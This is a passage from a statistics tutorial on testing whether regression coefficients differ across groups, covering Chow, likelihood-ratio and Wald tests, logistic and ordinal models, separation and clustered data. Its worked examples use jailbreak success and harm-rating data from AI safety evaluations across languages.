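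Some researchers stop at the first rejection in a Chow test. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 people in the United States and several language models to rate the morality of 30 scenarios, either in the original wording or with small changes that altered the meaning, such as cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" or "to shave him". The researchers regressed the mean rating of each reworded scenario on the mean rating of the original, then tested whether one regression line could fit both people and a model. The test rejected a shared line for Llama 3.1 (F = 5.47, p = 0.007) and for CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on human responses in psychology experiments (F = 6.36, p = 0.003).

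Those p-values match a test of the intercept and slope together, with 2 and 56 degrees of freedom. Schröder and colleagues report no separate test of the slope, so the models could have produced these rejections just by rating every reworded scenario higher or lower by the same amount. The correlation between original and reworded ratings was 0.54 for people and at least 0.80 for each of the two models, which makes that explanation less likely.

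The name "Chow test" is used for two different tests. In *Computing the Chow statistic*, Gould applies it to all the coefficients, but in *Chow tests* he applies it to the slopes alone and treats the intercept as an addition. Williams (2015), in the university handout *Interaction effects and group comparisons*, says that letting the intercepts differ is probably more common. In the example with English and Portuguese, one version rejects strongly and the other doesn't reject. Readers can usually tell which version a study used from the first number of degrees of freedom, which is k for a test of every coefficient and k − 1 for a test of the slopes.

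A slopes-only test needs the group indicator in the regression even though it doesn't test that indicator. Another exercise in Dougherty's guide relates employment growth to GDP growth in 27 developing and 23 developed countries. Separate regressions give slopes of 0.78 and 0.50, a difference of 0.28, or about 1.3 standard errors. Leaving out the indicator forces both groups to share an intercept, and the estimated difference in slopes rises to 0.78, nearly eight standard errors, mostly because it absorbs the difference in intercepts.

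The opposite choice, an indicator without interactions, assumes that the slopes are equal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) models 82,256 harm ratings with the raters' age group and gender as covariates, alongside the AI model and whether the prompt included an image. The age and gender covariates allow some groups of raters to be stricter overall. If younger raters were stricter only about prompts with images, detecting that would require an interaction between age and prompt format.

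### Testing chosen slopes and more than two groups

A team that uses role-play to choose prompts for further testing, for example, may care most about the slope of role-play. It can test δ₂ = 0 alone and let all the other coefficients differ between groups. In *Chow tests*, Gould predicts the prices of 74 cars from mileage and weight in two groups defined by repair record. Tested jointly, the two slopes differ between the groups (F = 5.61, p = 0.006). Tested separately, mileage gives p = 0.37 and weight gives p = 0.009, so the difference seems to lie in how price changes with weight.

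The individual tests don't always locate the difference so clearly. MathWorks' *chowtest*, the documentation for a MATLAB function, relates US food consumption to food prices and income before and after the Second World War. The joint test of the intercept and both slopes rejects equal coefficients in the two periods (p = 0.005), but the tests of the individual slopes don't (p = 0.99 for price and p = 0.11 for income). In a regression with price as the only feature, though, the slope of price does differ (p = 0.01).

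Comparing significance within each group is not a substitute for these tests. Williams points out that a feature can be significant in one group and not in the other because one sample is larger. If role-play has a slope of 20 points in both languages, a team with 200 English prompts and 20 Portuguese ones may well find it significant only in English. Williams also warns that unnecessary interaction terms reduce the power to detect real differences, which is a reason to test only a few slopes, chosen in advance.

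With more than two groups, the regression needs an indicator and a set of interactions for every group except one. For G groups and N prompts in total, the test of all coefficients has (G − 1)k and N − Gk degrees of freedom. If the team adds 200 Hindi prompts, the degrees of freedom are 8 and 588. Gould divides the same cars into three groups and gets F(6,65) = 2.28 (p = 0.046). The test rejects if any group differs from the others, so the team still has to find out which one does.

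### A new group with very few prompts

Suppose that the team has only three Hindi prompts at first. A regression with four coefficients fits three observations exactly, so S₂ is zero and the Hindi coefficients have no unique values. Chow's second test, the predictive test, covers this case by comparing the new outcomes with forecasts from the reference group:

F = [(S_pooled − S₁)/n₂] / [S₁/(n₁ − k)]

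The degrees of freedom are n₂ and n₁ − k. According to the software manual *Chow Tests*, SAS switches to this version automatically when either group has fewer observations than coefficients.

If S_pooled for the 200 English and three Hindi prompts is 12.9, then

F = (0.9/3) / (12.0/196) = 4.9

and p is about 0.003. To produce this result, the English predictor has to miss the rate of each Hindi prompt by roughly 55 percentage points. Even to reach the 5% level, it has to miss each one by about 40 points, so a gap of 12 points like the one in Portuguese would almost certainly go unnoticed. With a single new prompt, the test amounts to checking whether its rate falls within the usual 95% prediction interval, which here extends about 49 points on either side of the forecast.

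*Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change* (Dufour, 1980) shows how to run this test as one regression too. The analyst pools the data and adds a separate indicator for every new observation. Each indicator's coefficient equals that observation's forecast error, and its t-statistic measures how unusual the error is. The joint F test of these indicators is the predictive test.

This is useful because a few observations can cause a rejection. Dufour applied both of Chow's tests to an equation that relates growth in US national product to the money supply and government spending, with a break at 1970. Both tests rejected equal coefficients. But only 2 of the 28 quarters from 1970 to 1976 had clearly significant forecast errors, and neither test rejected without them. In a safety evaluation, two badly translated prompts might have the same effect.

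The predictive test is better at finding a difference than at confirming that there is none. With fewer prompts than coefficients, some changes in the coefficients have no effect on the forecasts for those prompts. For example, if none of the three Hindi prompts uses role-play, the test can't detect a different role-play slope in Hindi. The MathWorks documentation also warns that the predictive test can have much less power than the ordinary one when both groups are large enough to run either test. However, it cites a suggestion to use the predictive test when the regression may be misspecified in unknown ways.

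### The choice of baseline

According to *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024), all major statistics packages by default make one category of each categorical variable the baseline and give it no indicator. A feature's coefficient is then its slope in the baseline group, although many tables label it the "main effect".

In one of Dougherty's exercises, the coefficient for an extra year of schooling is 0.79 hours of work a week when women are the baseline and 0.10 when men are. The interaction coefficient changes from −0.69 to +0.69. The fit stays the same, with a sum of squared errors of 49,384 both times.

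With three groups, the choice also affects which differences appear in the output. Suppose the team now has 200 prompts in each language, and role-play has a slope of 20 points in English, 25 in Portuguese and 13 in Hindi. Each slope has a standard error of 3.4 points, about what the earlier error variance implies if half the prompts use role-play.

| Baseline | Interaction coefficients for role-play | p-values |
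|---|---|---|
| English | Portuguese +5, Hindi −7 | 0.30, 0.15 |
| Portuguese | English −5, Hindi −12 | 0.30, 0.01 |

With English as the baseline, neither interaction is significant, so a team that read only these p-values might conclude that the slope is the same in all three languages. With Portuguese as the baseline, the table includes the difference between the Portuguese and Hindi slopes, which is significant. The joint test that all three slopes are equal gives p of about 0.04 with either baseline. Changing the baseline doesn't change the regression's predictions, so the sums of squared errors stay the same, and F depends only on those sums and the degrees of freedom.

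The baselines of the features also matter. Higbee, in *Interpreting coefficients when interactions are in your model*, fits a regression with two factors, A and B, and their interaction. The coefficient of A has a p-value of 0.71 with one choice of baselines and 0.165 with another, because each choice compares the levels of A at a different level of B. An F test of A averaged over both levels of B gives p = 0.25 regardless of the baselines. In a jailbreak predictor with an interaction between language and attack category, the coefficient of the language indicator measures the gap between languages only for the baseline attack category.

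For numerical features, the corresponding choice is where to set zero. In Williams's data on the incomes of 500 people, the indicator for Black respondents has a coefficient of −2.55 (in thousands of dollars) without interactions and +3.41 with them. The second figure is the predicted gap between Black and other respondents who have no education and no job experience, and the data include few such people, if any. Subtracting each feature's average from its values makes the coefficient more useful, because it then gives the predicted gap for an average person or prompt.

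The group on which the team fitted the predictor is the natural baseline, because the interactions then measure how other groups' coefficients differ from those already in use. Dougherty advises against using a tiny, unrepresentative category as the baseline, since comparisons with it are of little interest. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how language models infer implied meaning, uses English as its baseline and joint tests for effects that involve several coefficients. When the differences between particular groups matter, an analyst can report comparisons for every pair. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports pairwise comparisons of the effect of jailbreaking across three models, although its regression compares each model with a single reference model.

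## Testing yes-or-no outcomes and ordered harm ratings

The F test in the previous section compared harmful-output rates, each averaged over 20 answers. Many datasets have only one answer per prompt, which a judge labels harmful (1) or harmless (0). Linear regression on such data can forecast impossible success rates. For example, if the rate starts at 10% and rises by 5 points per hundred words, the forecast for a 2,000-word prompt is 110%. The errors also can't have equal variance, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 5% and 0.24 when p is 40%.

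Logistic regression avoids both problems. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. A one-unit rise in a feature with slope β multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^β, the feature's odds ratio.

### Likelihood-ratio and Wald tests

Software fits a logistic regression by finding the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

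This is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the regression assigned to the outcomes that occurred. The logistic counterpart of the Chow test compares the log-likelihoods of the two separate regressions and the pooled one:

LR = 2(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ_pooled)

If the groups share all k coefficients, this likelihood-ratio statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom in large samples. If the pooled regression includes a group indicator, the test covers only the slopes and has k − 1 degrees of freedom.

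The data in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) provide an example. The regressions predict whether a biochemist working as an assistant professor in the United States wins promotion in a given year. The features are years in the job, the square of those years, the selectivity of the person's undergraduate college, articles published and the prestige of the department. The log-likelihood is −526.54 for 301 men and −306.19 for 177 women. With shared slopes and separate intercepts, it is −838.53 for everyone together. Then

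LR = 2(838.53 − 526.54 − 306.19) = 11.6

With 5 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.04, so the test rejects equal slopes.

The Wald test needs only the coefficients and standard errors from the separate regressions. For a single coefficient b with standard error s, it is

W = (b₁ − b₂)²/(s₁² + s₂²)

The coefficient for articles is 0.0737 for men (standard error 0.0116) and 0.0340 for women (0.0126). Each article therefore raises the odds of promotion by 7.6% for men and 3.5% for women. W is 5.37, and with 1 degree of freedom p is about 0.02. To test several coefficients at once, let d be the list of differences between the groups and V₁ and V₂ the covariance matrices of the two sets of estimates:

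W = dᵀ(V₁ + V₂)⁻¹d

This has one degree of freedom for each coefficient in d. The two tests usually agree in large samples, but the Wald test can fail badly when successes are rare.

### The choice of scale

Slopes that are equal in log-odds are generally unequal in percentage points. For example, an odds ratio of 2.11 raises a 5% success rate to 10% and a 40% success rate to about 58%.

| Success without role-play | With role-play, if the odds ratio is 2.11 | With role-play, if the slope is 5 points |
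|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% (odds ratio 2.11) |
| 40% | 58% | 45% (odds ratio 1.23) |

The same thing happens with groups A and C from the first section. Role-play raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in both, but the odds ratio is 3.9 in A, where success starts at 10%, and 2.3 in C, where it starts at 30%. With enough data, a slopes-only test would reject equal slopes in a logistic regression but not in a linear one.

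Which group shows the larger effect can depend on the scale. Suppose role-play raises jailbreak success from 5% to 15% in English and from 40% to 55% in Portuguese. The effect is larger in Portuguese in percentage points (15 against 10) but larger in English as an odds ratio (3.4 against 1.8). *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?* (Bloome and Ang, 2022) provides inequalities for checking for such reversals.

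Percentage points are the natural scale for forecasting how much harm will occur, since a 5-point increase on 10,000 prompts means 500 more harmful answers whatever the starting rate. A filter with a fixed threshold depends on the predicted probability itself. The choice of scale doesn't affect how prompts are ranked, because a prompt with higher log-odds always has a higher probability. Log-odds are still convenient for fitting the regression, and a team can convert the results to percentage points afterwards.

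The choice is harder when a team wants to apply an effect measured in one population to another with a different base rate. According to *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), only the difference in points can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline, for both yes-or-no and continuous outcomes. The difference may still differ between the two populations, because role-play, for example, can't add 20 points where 90% of prompts already succeed.

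### Allison's objection

Allison argued that the tests above can reject even when the underlying effects are the same. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever a hidden tendency to comply, y*, rises above zero:

y* = α₀ + α₁x + σε

Here ε is random with a fixed variance, and σ is the spread of all the causes that the features don't measure. The data contain only the sign of y*, which stays the same if every term on the right doubles. Logistic regression therefore can't estimate σ, and its slope is

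β₁ = α₁/σ

If α₁ is 1 in both languages but σ is 1 in English and 2 in Portuguese, the slopes will be 1 and 0.5.

The problem also arises without a hidden tendency. Suppose role-play multiplies the odds of success by 4 for every prompt in both languages. In English, every prompt has a 20% success rate without role-play and 50% with it. In Portuguese, half the prompts are on topics where the model refuses more often, and role-play raises their success rate from 5% to 17%. The other half go from 50% to 80%. A regression that leaves out topic compares the Portuguese averages, 27.5% and 48.7%, which give an odds ratio of only 2.5. Leaving out topic would not bias the slope in a linear regression, because the mix of topics is the same with and without role-play. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because it can change in this way, and *A Unified Framework for the Transportability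 of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) notes that non-collapsible measures are especially hard to generalize.

Among the biochemists, all five slopes were closer to zero for women, at 0.25 to 0.86 times the men's slopes. A larger σ for women would produce this pattern. Allison considers a larger σ plausible because women's careers in that period seem to have varied more.

### Allison's test and its assumption

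Allison's own test lets σ differ between the groups while keeping the underlying effects equal. Every slope for women must then equal the men's slope times the same factor, 1 + δ. The best fit has δ = −0.26 and a log-likelihood of −836.28. Comparing it with the separate regressions gives

LR = 2(836.28 − 526.54 − 306.19) = 7.1

with 4 degrees of freedom and p = 0.13. Letting the article coefficient differ as well gives a chi-square of 2.30 by the likelihood-ratio test (p = 0.13) and 3.14 by the Wald test (p = 0.08), so the difference is no longer significant.

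The gap in the article coefficient hasn't disappeared, though. Williams reran the analysis with and without a difference in σ in a handout also titled *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. Allowing the difference reduced the estimated gap from 0.038 to 0.030 and raised its standard error from 0.016 to 0.019, so the smaller estimate and the lower precision contribute about equally to the loss of significance.

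The test can separate σ from the effects only by assuming that at least one underlying coefficient is the same in both groups, and the result can depend on which one the analyst picks. Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, predicted diabetes among 16,226 older Americans and tested whether the coefficient for being female differed between white and nonwhite respondents. The p-value was 0.013 when they assumed that the coefficients for age and physical activity were equal across the two groups, 0.164 when they assumed this for income, and 0.120 when they assumed it for obesity. They had no substantive reason to prefer any of these assumptions.

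The test also can't detect a real difference that scales every effect by the same factor. Williams fitted a model that two other sociologists had designed for such differences, and it gave the same log-likelihood and the same −0.26. The biochemists' data are equally consistent with women's careers having more unmeasured variation and with every feature having a 26% weaker effect for women. Allison recommended using the test routinely, but Williams (2009) argued against that in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*.

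A simpler explanation for the article gap may be that extra articles matter less for people who already have many. When Williams added the square of the number of articles, the gap fell to 0.005 (p = 0.81) and the log-likelihood rose by 12.4, compared with only 0.6 from letting σ differ. If the effect of articles does shrink this way, a regression that assumes a constant effect can show a false difference between groups. Prompt length could easily behave the same way, so a team should try a curved term before concluding that the groups have different slopes or different unmeasured variation.

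### Comparing predicted probabilities

Long (2009), in *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities*, avoids the assumption by comparing probabilities instead of coefficients. Multiplying α and σ by the same number changes neither the outcomes nor their probabilities, so the data determine the probabilities even though they don't determine σ. For chosen feature values, the test is

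z = (p₁ − p₂)/√(Var(p₁) + Var(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' predicted probabilities. In a regression with articles as the only feature, a man with 15 articles has a 23% chance of promotion in a given year and a woman has a 14% chance (z = 4.11). With 7 articles the gap is 1.6 points, which is not significant. The answer therefore depends on where the analyst looks, and Long accepts this complexity as possibly more realistic.

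This test compares levels of probability, so comparing a feature's effect takes a different test. The analyst calculates how much the feature changes the probability in each group, then tests whether the two changes differ. In Long and Mustillo's data, the obesity coefficient is larger for white respondents than for nonwhite ones (p < 0.01, standard Wald test). But obesity's average effect on the probability of diabetes is only 2.2 percentage points larger for white respondents (p = 0.41). Diabetes was more common among nonwhite respondents (28% against 16%), so a smaller coefficient could produce a similar change in percentage points.

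An average effect depends on which cases are averaged. Curran, Meyer and Wu (2026), in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome*, simulated three groups with success rates of 5%, 25% and 45%. The true difference between the first two is 20 percentage points. Averaging the estimated effect over the whole sample overstated this difference by 38% when the third group made up half of the sample. A comparison between languages should average over the prompts that the conclusion is about. Using the same set of prompts for both languages prevents differences in the mix of prompts from affecting the comparison.

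### How far the objection matters for jailbreak predictors

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that the hidden-tendency version of the problem arises only when researchers want to know about the hidden variable. They examined 84 articles that cited this literature and had yes-or-no outcomes, and none explicitly distinguished a hidden outcome from the observed one.

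A team that wants correct forecasts also needs the observed coefficients to match, whatever the reason for a mismatch. In the example with two kinds of topic, suppose the team adjusts the English predictor's intercept to give the correct 27.5% for Portuguese prompts without role-play. With the English odds ratio of 4, the predictor will forecast 60% for prompts with role-play, but the true rate is 49%. A rejection from the ordinary likelihood-ratio test is therefore correct here, even though role-play has the same effect on the odds of every prompt. Allison himself allows that comparing the observed coefficients may be acceptable for purely descriptive purposes.

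Allison's test does suit a team that only ranks prompts. Its null hypothesis is that the groups' slopes differ by no more than a common positive factor. The test therefore can't detect a difference of that kind, but multiplying every slope by the same positive factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

Matching coefficients are not enough to show that role-play weakens a model's safeguards equally in both languages. The prompts with and without role-play also have to be otherwise comparable, ideally because the team wrote each prompt in both forms. The claim has to specify a scale as well. If it is about the harmful-output rate, comparing percentage-point differences between these prompts is enough, though the result holds only for that mix of prompts. If it is about the hidden tendency, the team needs either an assumption about σ or, as Kuha and Mills recommend, several separate measurements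 of the tendency.

Van Doren and Ford's red-teaming data give a rough idea of how large the distortion could be. In their logistic regression, the estimated variance between prompts that the features did not explain was 3.67 in squared log-odds. By Allison's approximation, ignoring variation of this size shrinks every slope to about 69% of its value for an individual prompt. In a group with half that variance, slopes would shrink to about 80%. A slope would look half as large as in the original data only if the variance were nearly seven times as large. Unequal variation also can't change a slope's sign. It could therefore plausibly explain why all the slopes in one group are somewhat smaller, but not why role-play helps attackers in one language and hinders them in another.

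### Ordered harm ratings

Ratings from 1 to 5 have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The cumulative logit model handles this with four thresholds, one for each boundary between neighboring ratings:

log[P(rating > j)/P(rating ≤ j)] = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τⱼ,  j = 1, 2, 3, 4

A high threshold τⱼ means that raters seldom give a rating above j. The slopes are the same at every boundary, an assumption that often fails and is worth testing. For instance, a feature may make harmless answers mildly harmful without making any answers extremely harmful.

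Groups can differ in thresholds as well as slopes. Suppose that, for prompts with all features at zero, one panel rates 30% of answers above 1, 20% above 2, 10% above 3 and 4% above 4. A second panel does the same, except that it rates only 1% above 4. The first three thresholds match, but the fourth is 1.4 higher for the second panel. A group indicator can't describe this difference because it moves all four thresholds by the same amount.

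To test for such differences, a team fits three regressions. The first shares thresholds and slopes across groups, the second gives each group its own thresholds, and the third gives each group its own slopes as well. Twice the rise in log-likelihood from one model to the next is a chi-square statistic, with 4 degrees of freedom for the thresholds and one per feature for the slopes. Forecasting how many answers people will rate 4 or 5 requires both thresholds and slopes to match across groups, while ranking answers requires only the slopes to match.

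Allison's objection applies to ordered ratings too, since σ divides the thresholds as well as the slopes. But ordered ratings contain more information about σ than yes-or-no outcomes do. If σ doubles, the slopes and the gaps between thresholds halve, whereas if a panel merely avoids the middle ratings, only the gaps shrink. Williams (2010) describes software for ordinal models in which σ can vary between groups, though these models still need assumptions about what the groups share.

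In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic and ordinal regressions to 52,272 ratings of answers in US English and Mexican Spanish. Their ordinal model includes interactions between language, AI model and prompt format. Only their logistic model includes interactions between language and attack technique, so only it tests whether the slope for role-play, one of the techniques, differs between the languages. That model counts any rating above 1 as a success, so it treats "mildly harmful" and "extremely harmful" answers alike. If severity matters, the ordinal model should also include the interactions between language and attack technique.

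### When a group has almost no successes

Suppose none of 50 Hindi prompts with role-play succeeds, while 3 of 50 without it do. The log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, so the likelihood keeps rising as the role-play coefficient falls, and no finite estimate exists. This is called separation. Software may stop with an error or print a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, which brings the Wald statistic close to zero however large the difference is. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, note that separation is common even in large samples if the regression has enough strong predictors.

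The usual remedy is Firth's method, which adds a penalty to the log-likelihood:

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

Here |I(β)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The determinant approaches zero as a coefficient goes to infinity, so the penalty rules out infinite estimates. In the Hindi example, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the counts for each kind of prompt. The odds become 0.5/50.5 with role-play and 3.5/47.5 without it, for an odds ratio of 0.13.

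*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that the penalty keeps logistic regression estimates finite and pulls predicted probabilities toward 50%, so the forecasts are too high when harm is rare. For the Hindi prompts, the forecasts average 3.9%, but only 3% of the prompts succeeded. A team that uses the regression for forecasting should re-estimate the intercept after fitting it.

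A likelihood-ratio test on the penalized log-likelihoods is a safer way to compare groups than a Wald test. *Periapical Bone Loss as a Signal of Risk for Prosthetic Screw Loosening*, a dental study in which one category had no events, preferred the likelihood-ratio test because Wald intervals are symmetric even though the likelihood in such data is skewed. But a penalty can't make up for a lack of data. In *Beyond Traditional Prognostic Scores*, a medical study with four deaths, Firth's method gave one risk score an odds ratio of 27, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 3,858.

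Bayesian priors also keep estimates finite. Ford and colleagues gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which makes odds ratios above about 55 unlikely in advance. Such a prior on an interaction term pulls the estimated difference between groups toward zero, the value under the null hypothesis. The pull is slight with tens of thousands of ratings, but it could hide a real difference if there are only three successes.

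## Handling repeated prompts, shared raters and unequal variances

The Chow test assumes that the error variance is equal in both groups and that observations are independent. Safety data usually violate both assumptions. Observations are not independent when a dataset contains many answers to the same prompt or many ratings by the same person, and the logistic version of the test also assumes independence. A test that ignores these problems can reject the null hypothesis far too often or far too rarely, even if the estimated coefficients are right on average.

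### When one group has noisier errors

When success rates differ between two languages, their error variances usually differ too. Logistic regression allows for this, so unequal variances are mainly a problem for linear regressions of rates or ratings.

How much it matters depends on the group sizes. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of prompts and σ₁² and σ₂² the error variances. If both groups are fairly large and have the same mix of features, the true variance of the differences between coefficients is R times the variance that the F test assumes, where

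R = (n₂σ₁² + n₁σ₂²)/(n₁σ₁² + n₂σ₂²)

With groups of equal size, R is 1 and the test works. Suppose a team has 200 English prompts and 50 Hindi ones, and the Hindi errors have twice the variance. R is then 1.5. When four coefficients are tested at the 5% level and are equal across the groups, the test will reject about 18% of the time. If the English errors have twice the variance instead, it will reject only about 0.7% of the time, so it will miss many real differences.

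Toyoda (1974) first warned about this in *Use of the Chow Test under Heteroscedasticity*, finding that when both groups are small, even moderate differences in variance considerably affect the false-rejection rate. Toyoda was too optimistic, though, in concluding that the test is well behaved if at least one group is very large. As the English group grows, R approaches the ratio of the Hindi variance to the English variance. If that ratio is 2, a huge English dataset makes the problem worse, raising the false-rejection rate to about 31%.

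Toyoda's results relied on an approximation. Schmidt and Sickles (1977), in *Some Further Evidence on the Use of the Chow Test under Heteroskedasticity*, calculated exact rates for particular sets of features. Giles and Lieberman (1991), in *Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test*, derived limits that hold for any features. The table gives some of Giles and Lieberman's upper limits for a regression with two coefficients, tested at the 5% level, when one group's error variance is ten times the other's.

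| Group sizes | Noisier group | Highest possible false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | either | 21% |
| 20 and 30 | the group of 20 | 29% |
| 20 and 30 | the group of 30 | 16% |
| 40 and 10 | the group of 10 | 51% |
| 40 and 10 | the group of 40 | 9% |

These are worst cases, and the lower limits are close to zero. Equal group sizes help, but they don't guarantee a valid test, because the groups may have different mixes of features. *Another Look at Chow's Test* (2004) reports simulations in which the F test behaves well if the groups are the same size and the variance changes moderately and in the same way within each group.

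### A Wald test for unequal variances

The usual replacement for the F test is the Wald test from the previous section, which the economist P. A. Watt proposed for this purpose in 1979. It estimates a separate error variance for each group:

W = dᵀ[s₁²(X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹ + s₂²(X₂ᵀX₂)⁻¹]⁻¹d

Here s₁² and s₂² are the estimated error variances, and X₁ and X₂ are the tables of feature values, each with a column of ones for the intercept. As before, d is the list of differences between the groups' coefficients, and the p-value comes from a chi-square distribution.

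Assuming equal variances can change the p-value for a difference in a single slope. Gould compared two versions of the Chow test on simulated data with 80 observations in the noisier group and 100 in the other. The groups' slopes for the first feature differ by 6.45. If the analyst assumes equal variances, the standard error of that difference is 2.62 (p = 0.015). Separate regressions give the two slopes standard errors of 0.64 and 2.84, which combine to √(0.64² + 2.84²) = 2.91, and p rises to about 0.03.

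The chi-square approximation is poor when a group is very small. *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity* (Namba, 2017) reports simulations with groups of 10 and 50 in which the Wald test falsely rejected the null hypothesis 7.5% to 10.6% of the time at the 5% level. The rate was 9.3% even when the variances were equal. A bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the test statistic W by repeatedly resampling the data, brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.4%. The analyst fits a regression to each group and keeps the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted outcomes. In each round, the analyst draws residuals at random from each group's own set, regresses them on the features and recalculates W. The true coefficients in these resampled data are zero in both groups, so the null hypothesis holds. The p-value is the share of rounds in which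 the new W exceeds the original one.

Variance can also differ between prompts within a group, for example if role-play prompts have less predictable results. Then each group needs a robust covariance matrix,

V = (XᵀX)⁻¹(Σ eᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ)(XᵀX)⁻¹

where eᵢ is the residual of prompt i and xᵢ the list of its feature values. The documentation of the software company Estima notes that analysts who want robust errors must use the single regression with interactions, since the formula with three sums of squares can't include them.

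### What 9,000 ratings are worth

Suppose nine people rate each of 1,000 answers. Their ratings of the same answer will be similar, so the ninth adds much less information than the first. If r is the correlation between two ratings of the same answer and m is the number of ratings per answer, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent ratings by a factor called the design effect:

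design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 9 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so the 9,000 ratings count as 9,000/5 = 1,800. The true standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times the one computed as if the ratings were independent. The same factor applies to the slope of a feature that is constant across an answer's ratings, such as whether its prompt used role-play. With the uncorrected standard error, a 5% test of that slope would falsely reject about 38% of the time. Adding raters per answer hardly helps, because each answer's ratings count as at most 1/r = 2 independent ratings.

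Answers to the same prompt are correlated too. The 52,272 ratings that Ford and colleagues collected in English and Spanish come from only 363 prompts, or 144 ratings per prompt. If ratings that share a prompt had a correlation of just 0.2, the design effect would be about 30, and the dataset would carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ratings.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this kind of dependence on MGSM, a test with 250 math questions in ten languages. Grouping the results by question raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The design effect is therefore about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on different versions of a question.

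Using the same prompts in both groups makes the comparison between them more precise. If an English prompt succeeds unusually often, its Portuguese translation probably does too, and that shared effect cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. If the two versions' errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, the difference has 40% of the variance it would have with unrelated prompts. An ordinary Chow test doesn't account for this correlation, so it may miss real differences.

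A simple alternative is to subtract each prompt's English rate from its Portuguese rate and regress the difference on the features:

y_Portuguese − y_English = δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + … + error

If the features have the same values in both versions, the δs are the coefficient differences from the regression with interactions. The null hypothesis is still that they are all zero, and unequal variances between the languages no longer matter.

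### Four ways to handle repeated observations

The simplest remedy is to average all the answers and ratings for each prompt into one value per group. Miller recommends calculating standard errors from such averages when a model answers each question several times. Extra answers have diminishing returns. If prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, collecting four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance of the overall average, but even unlimited answers would remove only two-thirds of it. Averaging also discards differences between raters, and it can't be used directly to estimate the effect of anything that varies between answers to the same prompt, such as the AI model.

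Cluster-robust standard errors keep every rating in the regression and change only the covariance matrix, not the coefficients. The formula adds up eᵢxᵢ over all the observations from the same prompt before squaring, so residuals that tend to have the same sign within a prompt increase the standard error. This works well with several hundred prompts, but with only a few clusters the standard errors are usually too small.

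A cluster bootstrap resamples whole prompts, keeping all of each prompt's answers and ratings together. In a matched design, it also keeps the two language versions of each prompt together. The analyst refits the regression on each resampled dataset and uses the covariance matrix of the resulting δs in the Wald test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, resamples this way.

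Resampling prompts alone ignores that the same people rate many prompts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this with DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the safety of all 350 conversations. They simulated a comparison between two AI models with 5,000 ratings. The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. In another dataset, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, keeping these batches together meant that a significant result needed two to five times as many ratings.

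Mixed models account for shared prompts and raters within the regression itself. They add a random intercept for each prompt, which raises or lowers all of that prompt's outcomes, and another for each rater, which represents that person's strictness. The software estimates how much these intercepts vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends explicit statistical modeling for AI benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the guidance, mixed models often give narrower intervals than simpler methods but require more assumptions.

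The guidance also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. One model may be significantly better than another on the fixed set but not on the wider population. If the result of a Chow test is meant to apply to future prompts, the test must count the choice of prompts as a source of error.

A mixed logistic regression's slopes are usually further from zero than those of an ordinary logistic regression, because odds ratios are non-collapsible. To forecast overall harm rates, a team can use an ordinary logistic regression with cluster-robust standard errors, or average a mixed model's predicted probabilities over the random intercepts.

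### Why a random intercept is not enough

A random intercept assumes that a prompt which succeeds unusually often in English does so by the same amount in Portuguese. In practice, the effect of language varies from prompt to prompt, perhaps because one translation loses the force of the original. A model for matched prompts therefore needs a random slope for language:

y = α + βx + δ₀g + δ₁gx + u + vg + ε

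As before, g is 0 for English and 1 for Portuguese. The random intercept u changes a prompt's outcomes equally in both languages, while the random slope v changes only its difference between the languages. If each prompt has m answers in each language, the difference between its two averages is δ₀ + δ₁x + v plus noise from the individual answers. Its variance around δ₀ + δ₁x is

τ² + 2σ²/m

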